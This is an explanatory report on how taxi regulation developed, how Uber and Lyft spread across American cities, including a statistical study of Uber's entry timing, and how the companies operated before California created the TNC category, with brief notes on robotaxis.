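# How Ride-Hailing Spread from City to City, Why Some Cities Resisted It, and What That Suggests for Robotaxis

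## What ride-hailing and robotaxis are, and how taxis were regulated before them

Ride-hailing is the sale of car trips through a phone app that matches a rider with a nearby driver. Uber carried its first passengers in San Francisco in 2010, and its rival Lyft started there in 2012. By 2022 Uber had entered 785 metropolitan areas in 70 countries, according to *Regulatory Distortion* (Anil and Ellison, 2022), an economic study of which American cities the company chose to enter. Some cities welcomed ride-hailing, while others fined drivers, sued the companies or wrote rules that led the companies to leave. Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver inside, have been entering cities since 2020, and they raise the same questions about who may sell rides on public streets and which government decides.

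Most of the quarrels over ride-hailing were quarrels about taxi rules, and those rules are a good deal older than the phone.

### How cities came to regulate taxis

England began regulating horse-drawn hackney carriages in 1635, and London issued its first carriage licences in 1662. *An Economic Analysis of Taxicab Regulation* (Frankena and Pautler, 1984), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, recounts that before 1929 American cities mostly capped taxi fares, made owners post their prices or fit meters, licensed drivers and required insurance. Few limited the number of cabs. Conflict over people selling rides in their own cars is about a century old. Around 1915, many cities restricted jitneys, private cars whose drivers picked up several strangers at once for a small fare, to protect their streetcar lines. Cities treated jitneys much more strictly than taxis.

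Limits on the number of taxis spread between 1929 and 1937. They are usually attributed to the Depression, when unemployed men rented cars and looked for fares. *Between Public and Private Mobility* (2016), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes too many cabs at the stands, uninsured drivers, overcharging and fistfights at the kerb. Cities stopped issuing licences and waited for the surplus to shrink. But some restrictions came before the Depression. Frankena and Pautler trace the first limits to fare wars in the late 1920s, and Los Angeles was already restricting new taxi companies in 1925.

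By the time Uber arrived, a taxi in a large American city typically worked under four sorts of rule:

- The city checked the driver's record, inspected the car and set a minimum level of insurance.
- The city fixed the fare, usually as a starting charge plus a rate per mile, with a rate per minute when the cab sat in traffic. Apart from a few peak-hour surcharges, the price did not move with demand.
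- The driver had to accept any passenger and any destination within the licensed area, so that busy districts would in effect pay for quiet ones. Compliance was patchy. Dispatch records from Boston, San Diego and elsewhere showed slower service in some neighbourhoods than in others.
- The city controlled how many cabs could operate, and often which companies could own them.

Cities controlled entry into the taxi business in different ways. New York, Chicago and Boston issued a set number of vehicle permits. Los Angeles had companies compete for franchises, and Denver gave each company a certificate for a stated number of cars. Phoenix and Washington, D.C., let in anyone who qualified. Smaller towns, where most people ordered cabs by telephone, often did little beyond safety checks.

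### The Haas Act and the medallion

New York went furthest, and its system became the most debated. The Haas Act, a city ordinance that took effect in March 1937, froze the number of taxis at roughly the number then on the road. Frankena and Pautler put the limit at 13,566, and a court opinion from the same year gives 13,555 cabs in operation. Anil and Ellison's figure of 16,900 is hard to reconcile with either. Existing owners had the right to renew their licences every year. A newcomer could get one only if the police department's hack bureau held a public hearing and found that the city needed more cabs.

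The hack bureau never used that power, and the city deleted the provision in 1971, according to *Villain or Bogeyman?*, Schaller and Gilbert's 1990s defence of the system. The number of cabs fell to 11,787 because the city did not reissue the licences of owners who left the trade.

Another clause let owners transfer their licences to one another. Because supply was frozen and the post-war city was growing richer, the right to run a cab acquired a market price. New Yorkers call this right a medallion, after the metal plate on the bonnet. When Schaller and Gilbert wrote, an individual owner's medallion sold for about $155,000 and a fleet's for $220,000. At a city auction in February 2014, the winning bids ran from about $805,000 to $965,000. One buyer, an immigrant from Bangladesh who had driven a cab for ten years, paid $910,013 with a partner and told the *New York Post* that the medallion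 would let him retire. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017), a legal study of what came next, opens with his story. Medallion prices began to fall in 2014.

Medallion owners don't have to drive, and many lease their cabs to drivers for a flat fee per shift, regardless of what the driver earns. According to Schaller and Gilbert, an average fleet driver in 1990 took in about $186 a shift, paid $81 for the lease and $14 for petrol, and kept $91. The taxi industry that later confronted Uber therefore included people with quite different stakes: investors who lived on lease fees, drivers who paid them, and owner-drivers with a large loan against a single medallion.

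### Whom the rules protected

The case for taxi regulation starts with the fact that someone hailing a cab on the street cannot inspect its brakes or insurance policy, and has no practical way to compare its price with the next cab's. Even Frankena and Pautler, who wanted to abolish most taxi regulation, accept that this can justify fare ceilings, vehicle standards and compulsory insurance.

Limits on the number of taxis need a further argument, and New York gave one in a 1937 ordinance. The city blamed unlimited entry for congestion, drivers' long hours and poor pay, higher insurance rates, and owners who moved their cabs between names to avoid paying accident victims. When a would-be cab owner sued for a licence in *Rudack v. Valentine*, the judge, Rosenman (1937), upheld the freeze and wrote that free competition had kept the trade "on the brink of ruin". But Rosenman only had to decide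 whether the city's reasons were reasonable, and he relied on the city's own inquiries for the facts.

The opposing view is that the limits served existing licence holders. Frankena and Pautler found that the pressure for them came from the established taxi fleets, their national association and the public transit companies, which all stood to lose from cheap cabs. From 1931 Los Angeles gave every new permit to existing firms. In 1934 Chicago set minimum fares, which are hard to justify as a benefit to passengers. By 1971 two Chicago companies under common ownership held 80 percent of the city's taxi licences and had been leaving a large share of them unused. Poorer people bore much of the cost, since they spend a larger part of their income on taxis than richer people do. Anil and Ellison describe another rule with no evident benefit to riders, under which a Boston cab that takes someone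 across the river to Cambridge must drive back empty.

In New York, drivers wanted the limit too. In 1934 some 2,000 of them took over Times Square in a protest over pay and corruption, and Anil and Ellison treat the Haas Act as the city's response. Protecting incumbents there partly meant keeping badly paid drivers from earning even less.

Some evidence of what the limits on taxi entry did comes from nineteen American cities that loosened them between 1965 and 1983. The National Academies judged the results mostly poor. New drivers crowded the stands at airports and big hotels, where there had been no shortage. They waited longer between fares, earned less per hour and fought over the lucrative trips. In Atlanta, the number of cabs doubled and service to minority neighbourhoods got worse. Of eighteen cities that removed limits, fourteen later brought some of them back, although that count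 comes from a study published by a taxi industry foundation.

Frankena and Pautler studied much the same experiment and found the results encouraging. They agreed about the airports, but said high fares there attracted the queues. For cabs ordered by phone, which they estimated at around 75 percent of taxi trips, they reported more companies, lower fares and quicker pick-ups in cities such as Seattle and Oakland. The National Academies disagree on this point too, saying that few new telephone dispatch companies appeared, because a newcomer needed heavy advertising and a large fleet before it could answer calls quickly.

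On balance the safety checks come out of this well and the fixed limit on numbers comes out badly, at least for trips that people order in advance. A customer on the phone can choose a company by reputation and price. Bruce Schaller, a taxi consultant and the co-author of the medallion defence, makes nearly the same concession. In a later report that Streetsblog LA (2016) summarised, Schaller argued that hailed cabs need closer regulation than dispatched ones because competition disciplines them less. (Schaller also wrote the paper behind much of the National Academies' chapter, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

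### The line between a hail and a booking

The law in many cities already distinguished cars that could be hailed in the street from cars that had to be booked. The New York City Administrative Code's *Section 19-501* defines a taxi as a licensed car "permitted to accept hails from passengers in the street". A car that collected only passengers who had booked was not a taxi, and was exempt from most of the rules for taxis.

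The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2014 Taxicab Fact Book* (2014) shows how large this second trade had become. The city had 13,437 yellow taxis, with a fixed supply and fares set by the commission. It also had about 25,000 liveries, or neighbourhood car-service vehicles, and about 10,000 "black cars" that mostly served corporate clients. Any new owner who met the requirements could operate a livery or black car. Dispatch bases set livery fares, while black-car operators agreed fares with their clients. Neither could legally pick up passengers who hailed them on the street, though Schaller and Gilbert note that many drivers did.

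For decades the legal line between street hails and bookings was tolerable because the two services felt different to use. Booking a car meant knowing a company's number and waiting longer than for a hail. Apps removed most of that difference. Someone on a street corner could tap a phone and have a car within minutes, which felt much like hailing one but legally counted as a booking. In New York the apps therefore grew inside the black-car category, which had no cap and required no medallion, as the local news site City Limits explains. Yellow-cab owners who had paid several hundred thousand dollars for the exclusive right to street hails found that it protected them from much less competition than before.

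Wyman concludes that hailed and app-ordered cars now compete for the same passengers, and that regulators should treat them together, with lighter rules for both. Most places have kept the distinction and still bar ride-hailing drivers from taking street hails. This has at least one practical benefit, because the crowding at taxi stands that spoiled the earlier experiments is unlikely to recur.

### An app trip, and the step from limousines to UberX

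The rider opens the app, which reads the phone's location, and enters a destination. The company shows a price. In the early years it often showed only its rates and a multiplier for busy periods, called surge pricing. Uber began quoting the full price in advance in 2016. When the rider confirms, the company's software offers the trip to a nearby driver, who has perhaps fifteen seconds to accept. The rider then sees the driver's name and car. The rider can also watch the car approach on a map, according to *Inside TRB's New Policy Research on the Transportation Sharing Economy* (2016), from the US transport department's Volpe Center. At the end of the trip, the company charges the rider's card, keeps a commission and passes the rest to the driver. The rider and driver rate each other.

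Ride-hailing companies have taken over several jobs that cities used to do for taxis. They set fares, let them rise when cars are scarce, and screen drivers. They also argued that their ratings and trip records made some of the older regulation unnecessary, but the National Academies found no documentation for that claim.

Uber's first service used this software with professional limousine drivers, who already held commercial licences and insurance. Regulators could object that the app let limousines operate like taxis, but the drivers and cars were at least known to the authorities. In July 2012 Uber announced UberX, which was at first a cheaper service that used hybrid cars instead of limousines. Lyft began that summer with ordinary people driving their own cars, and Uber opened UberX to such drivers in April 2013.

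That second step unsettled cities far more. It lowered prices and let the company recruit anyone with a decent car and a clean record, rather than only chauffeurs. It also meant that many drivers had no professional licence. Anil and Ellison write that Uber was not subject to the taxi rules, or at least behaved as if it were not. The company also said that its drivers were independent contractors, so any duty to comply fell on them. California responded in 2013 by creating a new legal category, the transportation network company (TNC), which many other states copied.

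The name UberX covered different services in different cities. New York refused to let people without a chauffeur's licence carry passengers for money, so UberX drivers there were licensed livery drivers with commercial insurance. Disputes over UberX could therefore be about unlicensed amateurs in one city and too many professional drivers in another.

### What changes with a robotaxi

A robotaxi trip looks to the passenger much like any other app trip, except that nobody is in the driver's seat. Software steers and brakes, using cameras and other sensors to track the road. During tests, a company usually keeps a safety operator in the car who can take over, but in this report a car with a safety operator aboard does not count as a robotaxi. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a service without safety operators to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020.

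An UberX driver provides the car and pays for its fuel and repairs. A robotaxi normally belongs to the company that runs the service or to a business partner, and the owner must also charge, clean and store it. Another company can take the booking. For example, riders can book some robotaxis through Uber's app.

People still help with these trips remotely. If the software can't handle a situation, such as a closed street or a police officer waving traffic through, the car can send its camera views to a remote worker. Most commonly, the worker answers a question or suggests a path, and the software keeps driving the car. Some companies also let remote staff slowly steer a stuck car out of the way. Other staff talk to passengers or send a crew to fetch a car that won't move.

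### Cities, states and national governments

An American city has the powers its state allows it. In 1937, for example, New York's charter let the city license cab drivers "subject to the Constitution and laws of the State". A state legislature can generally override a city's rules by passing a law. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher government's law removes a lower government's power to make its own rules.

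Taxi owners and drivers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sued the city for unequal treatment because ride-hailing cars worked under lighter rules. Wyman notes that a federal judge dismissed that claim in January 2017 because state law preempted local regulation of ride-hailing companies, so the city no longer had the power to regulate them.

Not all states leave taxi regulation to their cities. Counties regulate taxis in Florida and Maryland, and state agencies do so in Nevada and Colorado. The national government seldom gets involved in American taxi licensing, though Congress, which has special authority over Washington, D.C., blocked attempts to limit the number of cabs there. The national government's main role is to set safety standards for how manufacturers build cars, while states license drivers and cities manage much of the street and the kerb. With a robotaxi, the driver is part of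 what the manufacturer builds, so it is less obvious where the national government's job ends and the state's begins.

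## Why ride-hailing spread one city at a time, and in what order

American cities mostly wrote their own taxi rules, so a company that wanted to sell rides across the country faced hundreds of separate legal situations. Even under a single national law, ride-hailing would probably have spread city by city, because riders need a car that is already nearby. A company can use the same software and name in a new city, but it has to recruit new drivers there.

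### A car within a few minutes

A little geometry shows how many cars a city needs. Suppose that idle cars sit at random points across the city. The chance that a circle of radius r around the rider contains no car at all is then e^(−π × density × r²), where density means idle cars per square kilometre. Adding up that chance over every radius gives the expected straight-line distance to the nearest car:

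expected distance = 1/(2√density)

In a city of 100 km² with 25 idle cars, the nearest one is on average 1 km away. With 100 idle cars, the average falls to 500 metres, and with 400 it falls to 250 metres. Halving the distance takes four times as many cars because the average distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the density of idle cars.

Real cars bunch together downtown and at the airport, and they can't drive straight to the rider. On a rectangular street grid, the drive is on average about a quarter longer than the straight line. With that detour, a pick-up at 20 km/h takes nearly four minutes with 25 idle cars and nearly two minutes with 100. Going from 25 to 100 cars saves the rider about two minutes, and adding another 300 saves less than one.

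A ride-hailing company needs enough riders to keep its drivers busy, because a driver with nobody to pick up earns nothing and may soon go home. It also needs enough idle drivers to keep riders from giving up. On its first day in a new city, it has neither. Once a service is running, more riders attract more drivers, who in turn attract more riders, as Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019) point out in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*.

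By the same arithmetic, a head start over a competitor matters most while both fleets are small. A rival with a quarter of the leader's idle cars makes its riders wait about twice as long. Riders will notice if the leader's cars are eight minutes away and the rival's are sixteen, but when the leader's are one minute away, a rival at two minutes is still usable. Uber's managers told Paik and colleagues that the company planned to enter the economically large cities first and then reach all the others before its competitors, to build the largest network quickly.

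Uber did not take reservations, so it had to have cars waiting when people wanted them. In October 2011 the company had 32 employees, according to *Uber Hits Boston With Its Tech for Luxurious, On-the-Fly Rides* (Kutz, 2011). About half were engineers in San Francisco, and the rest ran operations in its cities. A "math department" forecast how many cars each city would need and how holidays, the time of day and the weather would change the number.

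Uber's 2014 company announcement, *205/55/24*, set a goal of having a ride five minutes away wherever the customer was. Uber had earlier advertised average arrival times of under 15 minutes in two of Atlanta's suburbs (Radford, *Movin' On Up*). Cutting the wait from 15 minutes to five at the same driving speed means cutting the distance to a third, which takes nine times as many idle cars per square kilometre. Uber could therefore offer service across a metropolitan area much more easily than it could provide short waits throughout it.

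### How Uber opened a city

Paik and two colleagues reconstructed Uber's launch routine from interviews with its regional managers, city officials and others. One of the three also signed up as a driver for both Uber and Lyft. Uber treated each city as a small start-up. A launch team arrived with a "playbook" of what had worked elsewhere. It covered how to find local managers, recruit the first drivers and stage publicity. The team typically stayed about eight weeks, though some launches took as little as four days.

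The team recruited drivers first, usually for three to four weeks, before it offered any rides to the public. Then it launched the service and sought riders with discounts, promotions and publicity stunts. Meanwhile it hired managers, often from local businesses, to run the service in that city after the team moved on. Those managers also had to explain the company to local regulators, most of whom knew little about it.

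For example, Uber launched in Boston in October 2011 with a team of two, whom Travis Kalanick, its chief executive, named in a post on the Uber blog. They had arrived several weeks earlier with few contacts. An early Uber investor with an office in the city introduced them to local technology executives and suggested people to hire. The job of Boston general manager was still vacant at launch. For opening night, the team picked a party where 500 technology workers were restaging their school prom, and gave everyone free rides there and back.

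Uber invited similar guests in different cities. In New York, it marked the launch with a dinner in the Meatpacking District for people from the technology industry (Uber, 2011). In Seattle, it held a dinner for the city's "tech, business and cultural innovators" (Uber, 2011). Uber's *Chicago's First Week* (2011) describes business and technology leaders arriving at a hotel dinner in Uber cars. These were sensible first customers for an expensive limousine service, since they owned smartphones, travelled between cities and talked to journalists. A few hundred people who live and work in the same districts can also keep a small fleet busy before the company has enough cars to serve the whole city.

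Uber aimed later promotions at a wider audience. In Detroit, it gave free UberX rides for most of November 2013, according to Wayne State University's *UberX now available in Detroit, offering free rides through November* (2013). In the Atlanta suburbs, it gave everyone one free ride worth up to $30.

Uber could launch in a city without buying cars, opening a garage or building a dispatch centre. The main costs were a few people's time and the subsidised rides, and Uber could recover part of them from its commission, which was 20 percent in 2011. Once the service became popular in a city, the fleet could grow very large. Four years after the Boston launch, Uber had 45,000 drivers in Massachusetts, who had made 28 million trips, according to Uber's *Thanking Those Who Keep Massachusetts Moving* (2015).

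### The first cities

The dates below come mostly from day counts that Anil and Ellison published for Uber's and Lyft's early entries. The dates for San Francisco and Atlanta come from Uber's announcements.

| City | Uber opened | Lyft opened |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | late May or 1 June 2010 | July 2012 |
| New York | 3 May 2011 | July 2014 |
| Seattle | August 2011 | April 2013 |
| Chicago | 22 September 2011 | May 2013 |
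| Boston | 24 October 2011 | about 1 June 2013 |
| Washington, D.C. | December 2011 | August 2013 |
| Los Angeles | March 2012 | January 2013 |
| Philadelphia | early June 2012 | January 2015 |
| San Diego | June 2012 | July 2013 |
| Atlanta | summer 2012 | August 2013 |

Anil and Ellison date the San Francisco launch to March 2011, which is clearly too late. *Introducing #UberEverywhere* (Haydu, 2013), a company post, gives May 2010, and Uber's *Five Years and 311 Cities Later* (2015) gives 1 June 2010. Anil and Ellison also put Uber in Atlanta by August 2011. But when Chicago opened in September 2011, *Fancy Car Service Launching in Chicago* (Abernethy, 2011) counted it as the fourth city, after San Francisco, New York and Seattle, and Uber (2013) also placed it fourth. Uber was still treating Atlanta as a novelty in August 2012, when *"How Do You Uber?" Contest* (Radford, 2012) included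 the phrase "now that we're in the ATL". The year given for Atlanta is probably a typing error.

Uber took eleven months to expand from its first city to its second. It then added Seattle, Chicago, Boston and Washington before the end of 2011. These are all big, rich cities, but Uber did not expand strictly in order of population. It launched in Seattle before Chicago and Los Angeles, which are much larger. Houston and Dallas were not among its first ten cities, and it did not launch in Miami until May 2014.

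Kalanick said he chose Chicago for its nightlife, its seven months a year of awful weather, and its number of sports arenas (quoted in Abernethy). All three produce crowds of people who want a car at the same moment and would rather not stand outside looking for one. They would also pay extra. Uber's limousines cost about 50 percent more than a cab in Chicago, and Kutz reports an average of about 60 percent more across Uber's cities.

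Unlike a taxi company considering a new city, Uber could also see where people were already trying to use its service. Jambu Palaniappan, who ran its expansion in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and India, said that thousands of people in Manchester had downloaded the app, signed up and tried to request rides before Uber arrived. Anil and Ellison cite his remark as evidence that Uber chose cities by measured demand.

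Lyft usually entered a city after Uber, by well over a year on average in the ten cities in the table. It followed a similar order, but Los Angeles was among its first cities, and it didn't enter New York until two years after it launched. Across the 52 cities for which Anil and Ellison had entry dates for both companies through 2015, the average gap was only 173 days, and Lyft arrived first in 18. By 2015, both companies were competing to enter smaller cities.

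### Most of the map in two years

Uber's early launches offered limousines. UberX often followed much later, so many cities have two entry dates. Detroit got the limousine service in March 2013 and UberX that November. In Atlanta, Uber announced UberX, "at taxi prices", about a year after its limousine service began.

Paik and colleagues tracked UberX in 208 American markets. Uber introduced it slowly at first, then launched it in about 90 percent of those markets between the summer of 2013 and the summer of 2015. Growth slowed at the end of 2015, apparently because few sizeable markets remained.

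Lower prices did much to help Uber expand into smaller cities. When UberX first came to Boston, according to Anil and Ellison, it charged $2 to start, 20 cents a minute and $1.24 a mile. A Boston taxi charged $2.60 to start and $2.80 a mile. A three-mile trip that took 12 minutes would have cost about $8 by UberX and $11 by taxi, before any tip or surge pricing. Uber's earlier limousine service had depended on customers willing to pay well over the taxi fare, and only a big city has enough of them in one place to keep cars busy. At UberX prices, a much smaller town could supply enough riders, and it could supply enough drivers too because Uber no longer needed professional chauffeurs.

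Uber's own counts show its expansion accelerating. Haydu reported 48 cities in 19 countries in October 2013. The company passed 100 cities in the spring of 2014, then reached 205 that August and 311 by June 2015. On 28 August 2014 it opened 24 markets, the last of 43 that month. They included Blacksburg and Charlottesville in Virginia, Norman in Oklahoma and Fayetteville in Arkansas, all university towns. Uber's hundred or so American cities then covered 55 percent of the country's population. Outside the United States, its expansion followed city size less closely, and 45 of the world's 100 most populous cities still had no Uber that day.

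If each launch took eight weeks, forty-three launches a month would have required nearly eighty teams working at once. More likely, teams spent much less time in many small towns, or one team opened several neighbouring places together.

City counts of this kind also depend on what a company counts as a city. Uber's first service area stretched hundreds of kilometres through California, from Mendocino in the north to Monterey in the south, and counted as one city. Years later, Uber explained in *10,000 cities* that it would count the individual cities inside its service areas instead of the areas themselves, which raised the total from a little over 900 to more than 10,000 without any new launches.

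### Did strict taxi rules attract Uber?

City size and wealth affected the order in which Uber entered cities. Anil and Ellison studied whether taxi rules did too. They predicted that some kinds of strict rules would lead Uber to enter a city sooner, because the rules restricted taxis while Uber mostly did not follow them. Rules that kept cabs scarce or inflexible left dissatisfied customers for any company that could get around them. On this reasoning, the order in which Uber entered cities gives a clue to which rules held the taxi trade back most.

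They collected taxi rules for 250 American cities and towns from official websites and by telephoning local agencies. Uber had entered 161 of these places by August 2015. Each rule got a score between 0 and 1, with 1 the strictest, and the scores went into three indexes:

- Safety covers the maximum age of cars, the minimum age of drivers, the length of the working day, medical certificates, fingerprinting and background checks.
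- Operations covers fixed or maximum fares, compulsory 24-hour service, pick-ups only at cab stands, radio dispatch, limits on advertising and the number of taxis one operator may run.
- Barriers covers fees for drivers, companies and cars, minimum fleet sizes, approval of the company's insignia, and proof that the public needs another taxi service.

Los Angeles, Tupelo in Mississippi and Modesto in California had the strictest rules, and each averaged at least 0.85 across the three indexes. Boston averaged 0.57 and Scranton, Pennsylvania, 0.21.

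The study then assumes that Uber's expected profit in a city is

Xβ + log t − C

and that Uber enters as soon as this rises above zero. X stands for the city's measurable traits, such as its population, wages, railways and three rule scores. β is the weight that each trait carries. The number of days since 1 March 2009 is t, and C is Uber's cost of operating in that city, which the researchers could not observe. Because log t keeps growing, every city becomes worth entering eventually. Attractive traits bring the date forward. Suppose Uber would otherwise have entered a city on day 2,000, in August 2014. If the city's traits were worth 0.69 more (0.69 is the logarithm of 2), Uber would have entered on day 1,000, in November 2011.

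Anil and Ellison estimated the weights with a hazard model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here it is used to study how long cities went without Uber. The model compares cities that Uber had just entered with cities still waiting. Traits more common among the cities just entered get positive weights. The 89 cities that Uber hadn't reached by August 2015 are also included, since each is known to have waited at least that long. A weight of 0.69 means twice the chance of entry at any given moment, and a weight of 1.1 means three times the chance.

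Ordinary features of a city, such as its population and public transport, explained most of the differences in when Uber arrived. Doubling a city's population raised the chance of entry at any given moment by about 60 percent. Cities with a subway had four to eight times the chance of otherwise similar cities, though only about ten of the 250 cities had one. Anil and Ellison suggest that Uber came sooner to these cities, even though subways compete with it, because they also tend to have traffic jams and expensive parking, or because people combine the train with a car ride. When they ranked all the traits by how well they predicted the entry date, population came first, followed by population density, commuter rail, average wages, subways and light rail. The highest-ranked taxi rule, compulsory 24-hour service, came seventh.

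Anil and Ellison report that barriers had an effect in the predicted direction. At any given moment, and with other traits equal, Uber was three times as likely to enter a city with the highest barriers as one with the lowest. Safety rules had no detectable effect. Anil and Ellison explain that passengers would have demanded safety checks anyway, or that Uber had adopted similar ones itself. The results for operations rules were mixed.

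### How well the result holds up

The threefold figure is near the top of what the study found. The study's four versions of the model gave barriers weights from 0.77 to 1.21, which translate into ratios between 2.2 and 3.4. Even the highest estimate has a margin of error from about 1.5 to 7. The ratio also compares cities at the two extremes of strictness. For a city with barriers one standard deviation stricter than average, the chance of entry was only about 25 to 35 percent higher.

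The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In a 2017 draft by Anil and Ellison, the ratios for barriers ranged from 1.7 to 2.6, and one of the four was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. In some runs of that draft, operations rules looked stronger than barriers. In the 2022 version, operations rules met even the loosest usual standard of significance in only one of the four runs. The barrier effect has the same sign in both versions, which is reassuring, but its size depends on fairly small changes in the data.

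Safety rules may have affected entry even though the study detected no effect. The estimates are so imprecise that they are consistent with the strictest safety rules doubling the chance of entry or cutting it to a third.

The data on taxi rules also have gaps, and they date from 2015, although they are used to explain decisions going back to 2010. Anil and Ellison argue that taxi rules had changed little for years and that cities had not yet begun rewriting them because of ride-hailing, but they had only anecdotal evidence for the first point. In two of the four runs, they assumed that a city didn't have a rule if they found no trace of it. This could create a false pattern, because a small town with a poor website would seem to have few rules and would also be a place that Uber reached late. But the barrier effect was somewhat larger in the two runs that left the missing rules out, so this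 assumption can't have produced it.

The choice of rules is a more serious weakness. The barriers index omits citywide caps on the number of taxis, the best-known barrier and the basis of the medallion system, so the study is not good evidence that medallions attracted Uber. Miami had tradable medallions, yet Uber arrived there almost three years later than in Seattle. Of the six rules in the index, only the approval of insignia was among the useful predictors in the 2022 ranking, which left out even proof of public need, the plainest attempt to keep competitors out. Such rankings can drop a variable merely because it overlaps with another, so this is only a warning sign. The study also leaves out the rules for limousines, which applied to Uber's first service.

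A lucrative taxi trade could also explain why Uber launched earlier in cities with tighter taxi rules. It gives taxi owners more reason to lobby for barriers, and it would attract Uber whatever the rules were. The study controls for population, wages and railways, but not for the bars, bad weather and stadiums that Kalanick mentioned in Chicago. If cities with a lot of nightlife had both tighter taxi rules and earlier Uber launches, the study would overstate the effect of the rules.

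Paik and colleagues asked an Uber regional manager whether the taxi companies' political strength had ever affected where or when Uber launched. The manager said no: "We were only concerned about the market size or income level." That agrees with the ranking, in which population and wages came near the top. It doesn't quite contradict the barrier effect, because Uber could have responded to a city's taxi rules without reading them. If the rules made cabs hard to find, more people would download the app, and Uber would see the sign-ups. Uber's launch post for Atlanta treated bad taxis as a selling point, telling new customers that the only thing worse than the city's traffic was trying to get a cab.

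On balance, Uber went first to cities where many well-paid people lived close together. Scarce taxis probably made some of those cities more attractive, though how much is uncertain. The expected strength of local opposition seems to have made little difference to the order. The manager said in December 2014 that the question no longer mattered, because by then Uber expected hostility from taxi companies and regulators everywhere.

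## How companies operated before the law allowed it

Uber and Lyft rarely waited for permission before carrying passengers. They told regulators that they were technology companies, not transport companies, and so didn't need a carrier's licence. They usually kept operating after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, an official order to stop that threatens penalties. When inspectors fined drivers, the companies sometimes paid the fines. If a government looked likely to act more firmly, they asked riders to complain to their politicians. Many of these disputes ended with a new legal category that suited the companies.

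### A business plan that depends on changing the law

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, a 2016 paper by the law professors Barry and Pollman, named this approach. A regulatory entrepreneur starts a business that needs a change in the law to grow, or even to be legal, and plans from the start to bring that change about. Companies have always lobbied, but mostly to protect something they already do legally. American carmakers, for example, fought fuel-efficiency rules, but they were not founded on the expectation of changing the law. Uber's investors were betting on a change in the law as well as on an app. Barry and Pollman also count Google's self-driving cars as an example, because the business could not succeed unless states allowed the cars on their roads.

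If officials reliably decline to enforce the old statute, the company gets much the same benefit as it would from a new one. Meanwhile it tries to become "too big to ban", so popular that stopping it would lose a politician votes. This explains some prices that otherwise look foolish. Uber at one point cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 percent and made up the difference to drivers. On a trip that used to cost $10, the driver had received $8 after Uber's 20 percent commission. The rider now paid $7.50 and the driver still got $8, so Uber lost 50 cents but gained a customer who would object if the city took the service away.

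### San Francisco, from the first letter to the new rules

San Francisco's taxis were unreliable. In a 2001 test, researchers phoned for a cab 588 times, and one came 237 times, or 40 percent of the time. A manager at the taxi company Luxor Cab said the company was losing 50,000 orders a month because it had no cars to send. These figures come from Flores Dewey and Rayle (2016), *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco*, a draft case study for Harvard University.

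In September 2010, a few months after Uber (then called UberCab) launched, taxi drivers complained about it to the city's transport agency. On 19 October the agency ordered the company to stop, arguing that its name made it a taxi company. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that licenses limousines, sent its own notice the next day. It argued that Uber was operating as a carrier without a permit because it collected the passenger's money and paid a limousine firm to do the driving. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name, but Flores Dewey and Rayle found no evidence that it responded in any other way, or that the CPUC enforced its order. Four months later, with both orders still formally in force, Uber raised $11 million to expand to other cities.

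Uber had a respectable defence in 2010, since its drivers held limousine licences and its passengers did book, if only minutes ahead. Lyft and Sidecar, a smaller San Francisco rival, had a much weaker one in 2012, because their drivers were ordinary people in their own cars. Both companies studied the rules and consulted regulators before they launched. They concluded that neither a taxi medallion nor a limousine permit would work for someone who wanted to drive a few hours a week, and neither company applied for a permit. They relied on an exemption for carpooling in state law, which came with three conditions:

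- The trip had to be incidental to a journey that the driver was making anyway. Sidecar made passengers enter a destination, so that drivers could in theory pick riders who were going their way.
- Profit could not be the main purpose. Both companies asked passengers for "suggested donations" and avoided the word "fare".
- The trip had to be work-related. The companies argued that they only supplied the app and were not responsible for how people used it.

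Regulators did not believe the companies' claim that they offered ridesharing. Christiane Hayashi, who oversaw taxis for San Francisco, recalled that Lyft co-founder John Zimmer admitted to her that the service wasn't ridesharing. The companies also denied being carriers, and Lyft wrote in its terms of service that it did not provide transportation. Uber's San Francisco manager later compared the company to a travel website, which sells plane tickets without being an airline. Unlike a travel website, however, Uber set the fare and assigned the driver for each trip.

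Uber at first wanted the law enforced, at least against its competitors. In June 2012 its representatives asked the CPUC to shut Lyft down and warned that Uber would otherwise start a similar service. In April 2013 Travis Kalanick published a general rule for such cases. If a competitor had operated in a city for 30 days without direct enforcement against its drivers, Uber would treat this as "tacit approval" and offer the same kind of service.

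In August 2012 the CPUC ordered Lyft and Sidecar to stop operating, but both continued. In November it issued citations of $20,000 each to Lyft, Sidecar and Uber. It had found no proof that the companies carried the required insurance, and they had not enrolled drivers in the state's drug-testing and driving-record programmes.

This frightened the companies more than the letters had, and they set out to change the rules. A Sidecar investor started an online petition, which drew just over 6,000 signatures. Lyft hired a former chief of staff to the governor as a lobbyist, and Sidecar already employed a former CPUC commissioner. In December all five commissioners voted to begin writing rules for the new services. In January 2013 the companies agreed to prove that they had insurance and to check drivers' criminal and driving records. The CPUC suspended its orders and cancelled the fines.

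On 19 September 2013, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) unanimously created a legal category called the transportation network company, or TNC, for organisations that use an app or online platform to connect paying passengers with drivers in their personal vehicles. The state would license each company, which could then approve as many drivers and cars as it wanted and set its own fares. The company had to check drivers' records, put each car through a 19-point inspection and carry at least $1 million of liability insurance per incident during trips. It also had to pay the CPUC a third of one percent of its revenue from these services and report data on its trips every year.

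The CPUC's rules had gaps. They did not specify who should inspect the cars. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver who had the app open but no passenger struck and killed a six-year-old girl, Sophia Liu, and Uber's insurance did not cover the accident. California changed the law in 2014 to require some insurance coverage whenever a driver has the app open. Uber also withheld data it had agreed to supply, and in July 2015 the state imposed a $7.3 million fine. By then, 22 states had adopted regulations similar to California's.

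### Why California's officials chose to help

This outcome was not inevitable, since regulators at both agencies thought the services were illegal and the taxi companies expected someone to step in. *How cities use regulation for innovation* (Flores and Rayle, 2017), a later paper by the same two researchers, attributes the result largely to Ed Lee, the mayor of San Francisco, and Michael Peevey, the president of the CPUC. The paper draws on interviews with 27 regulators, politicians, company leaders and taxi representatives.

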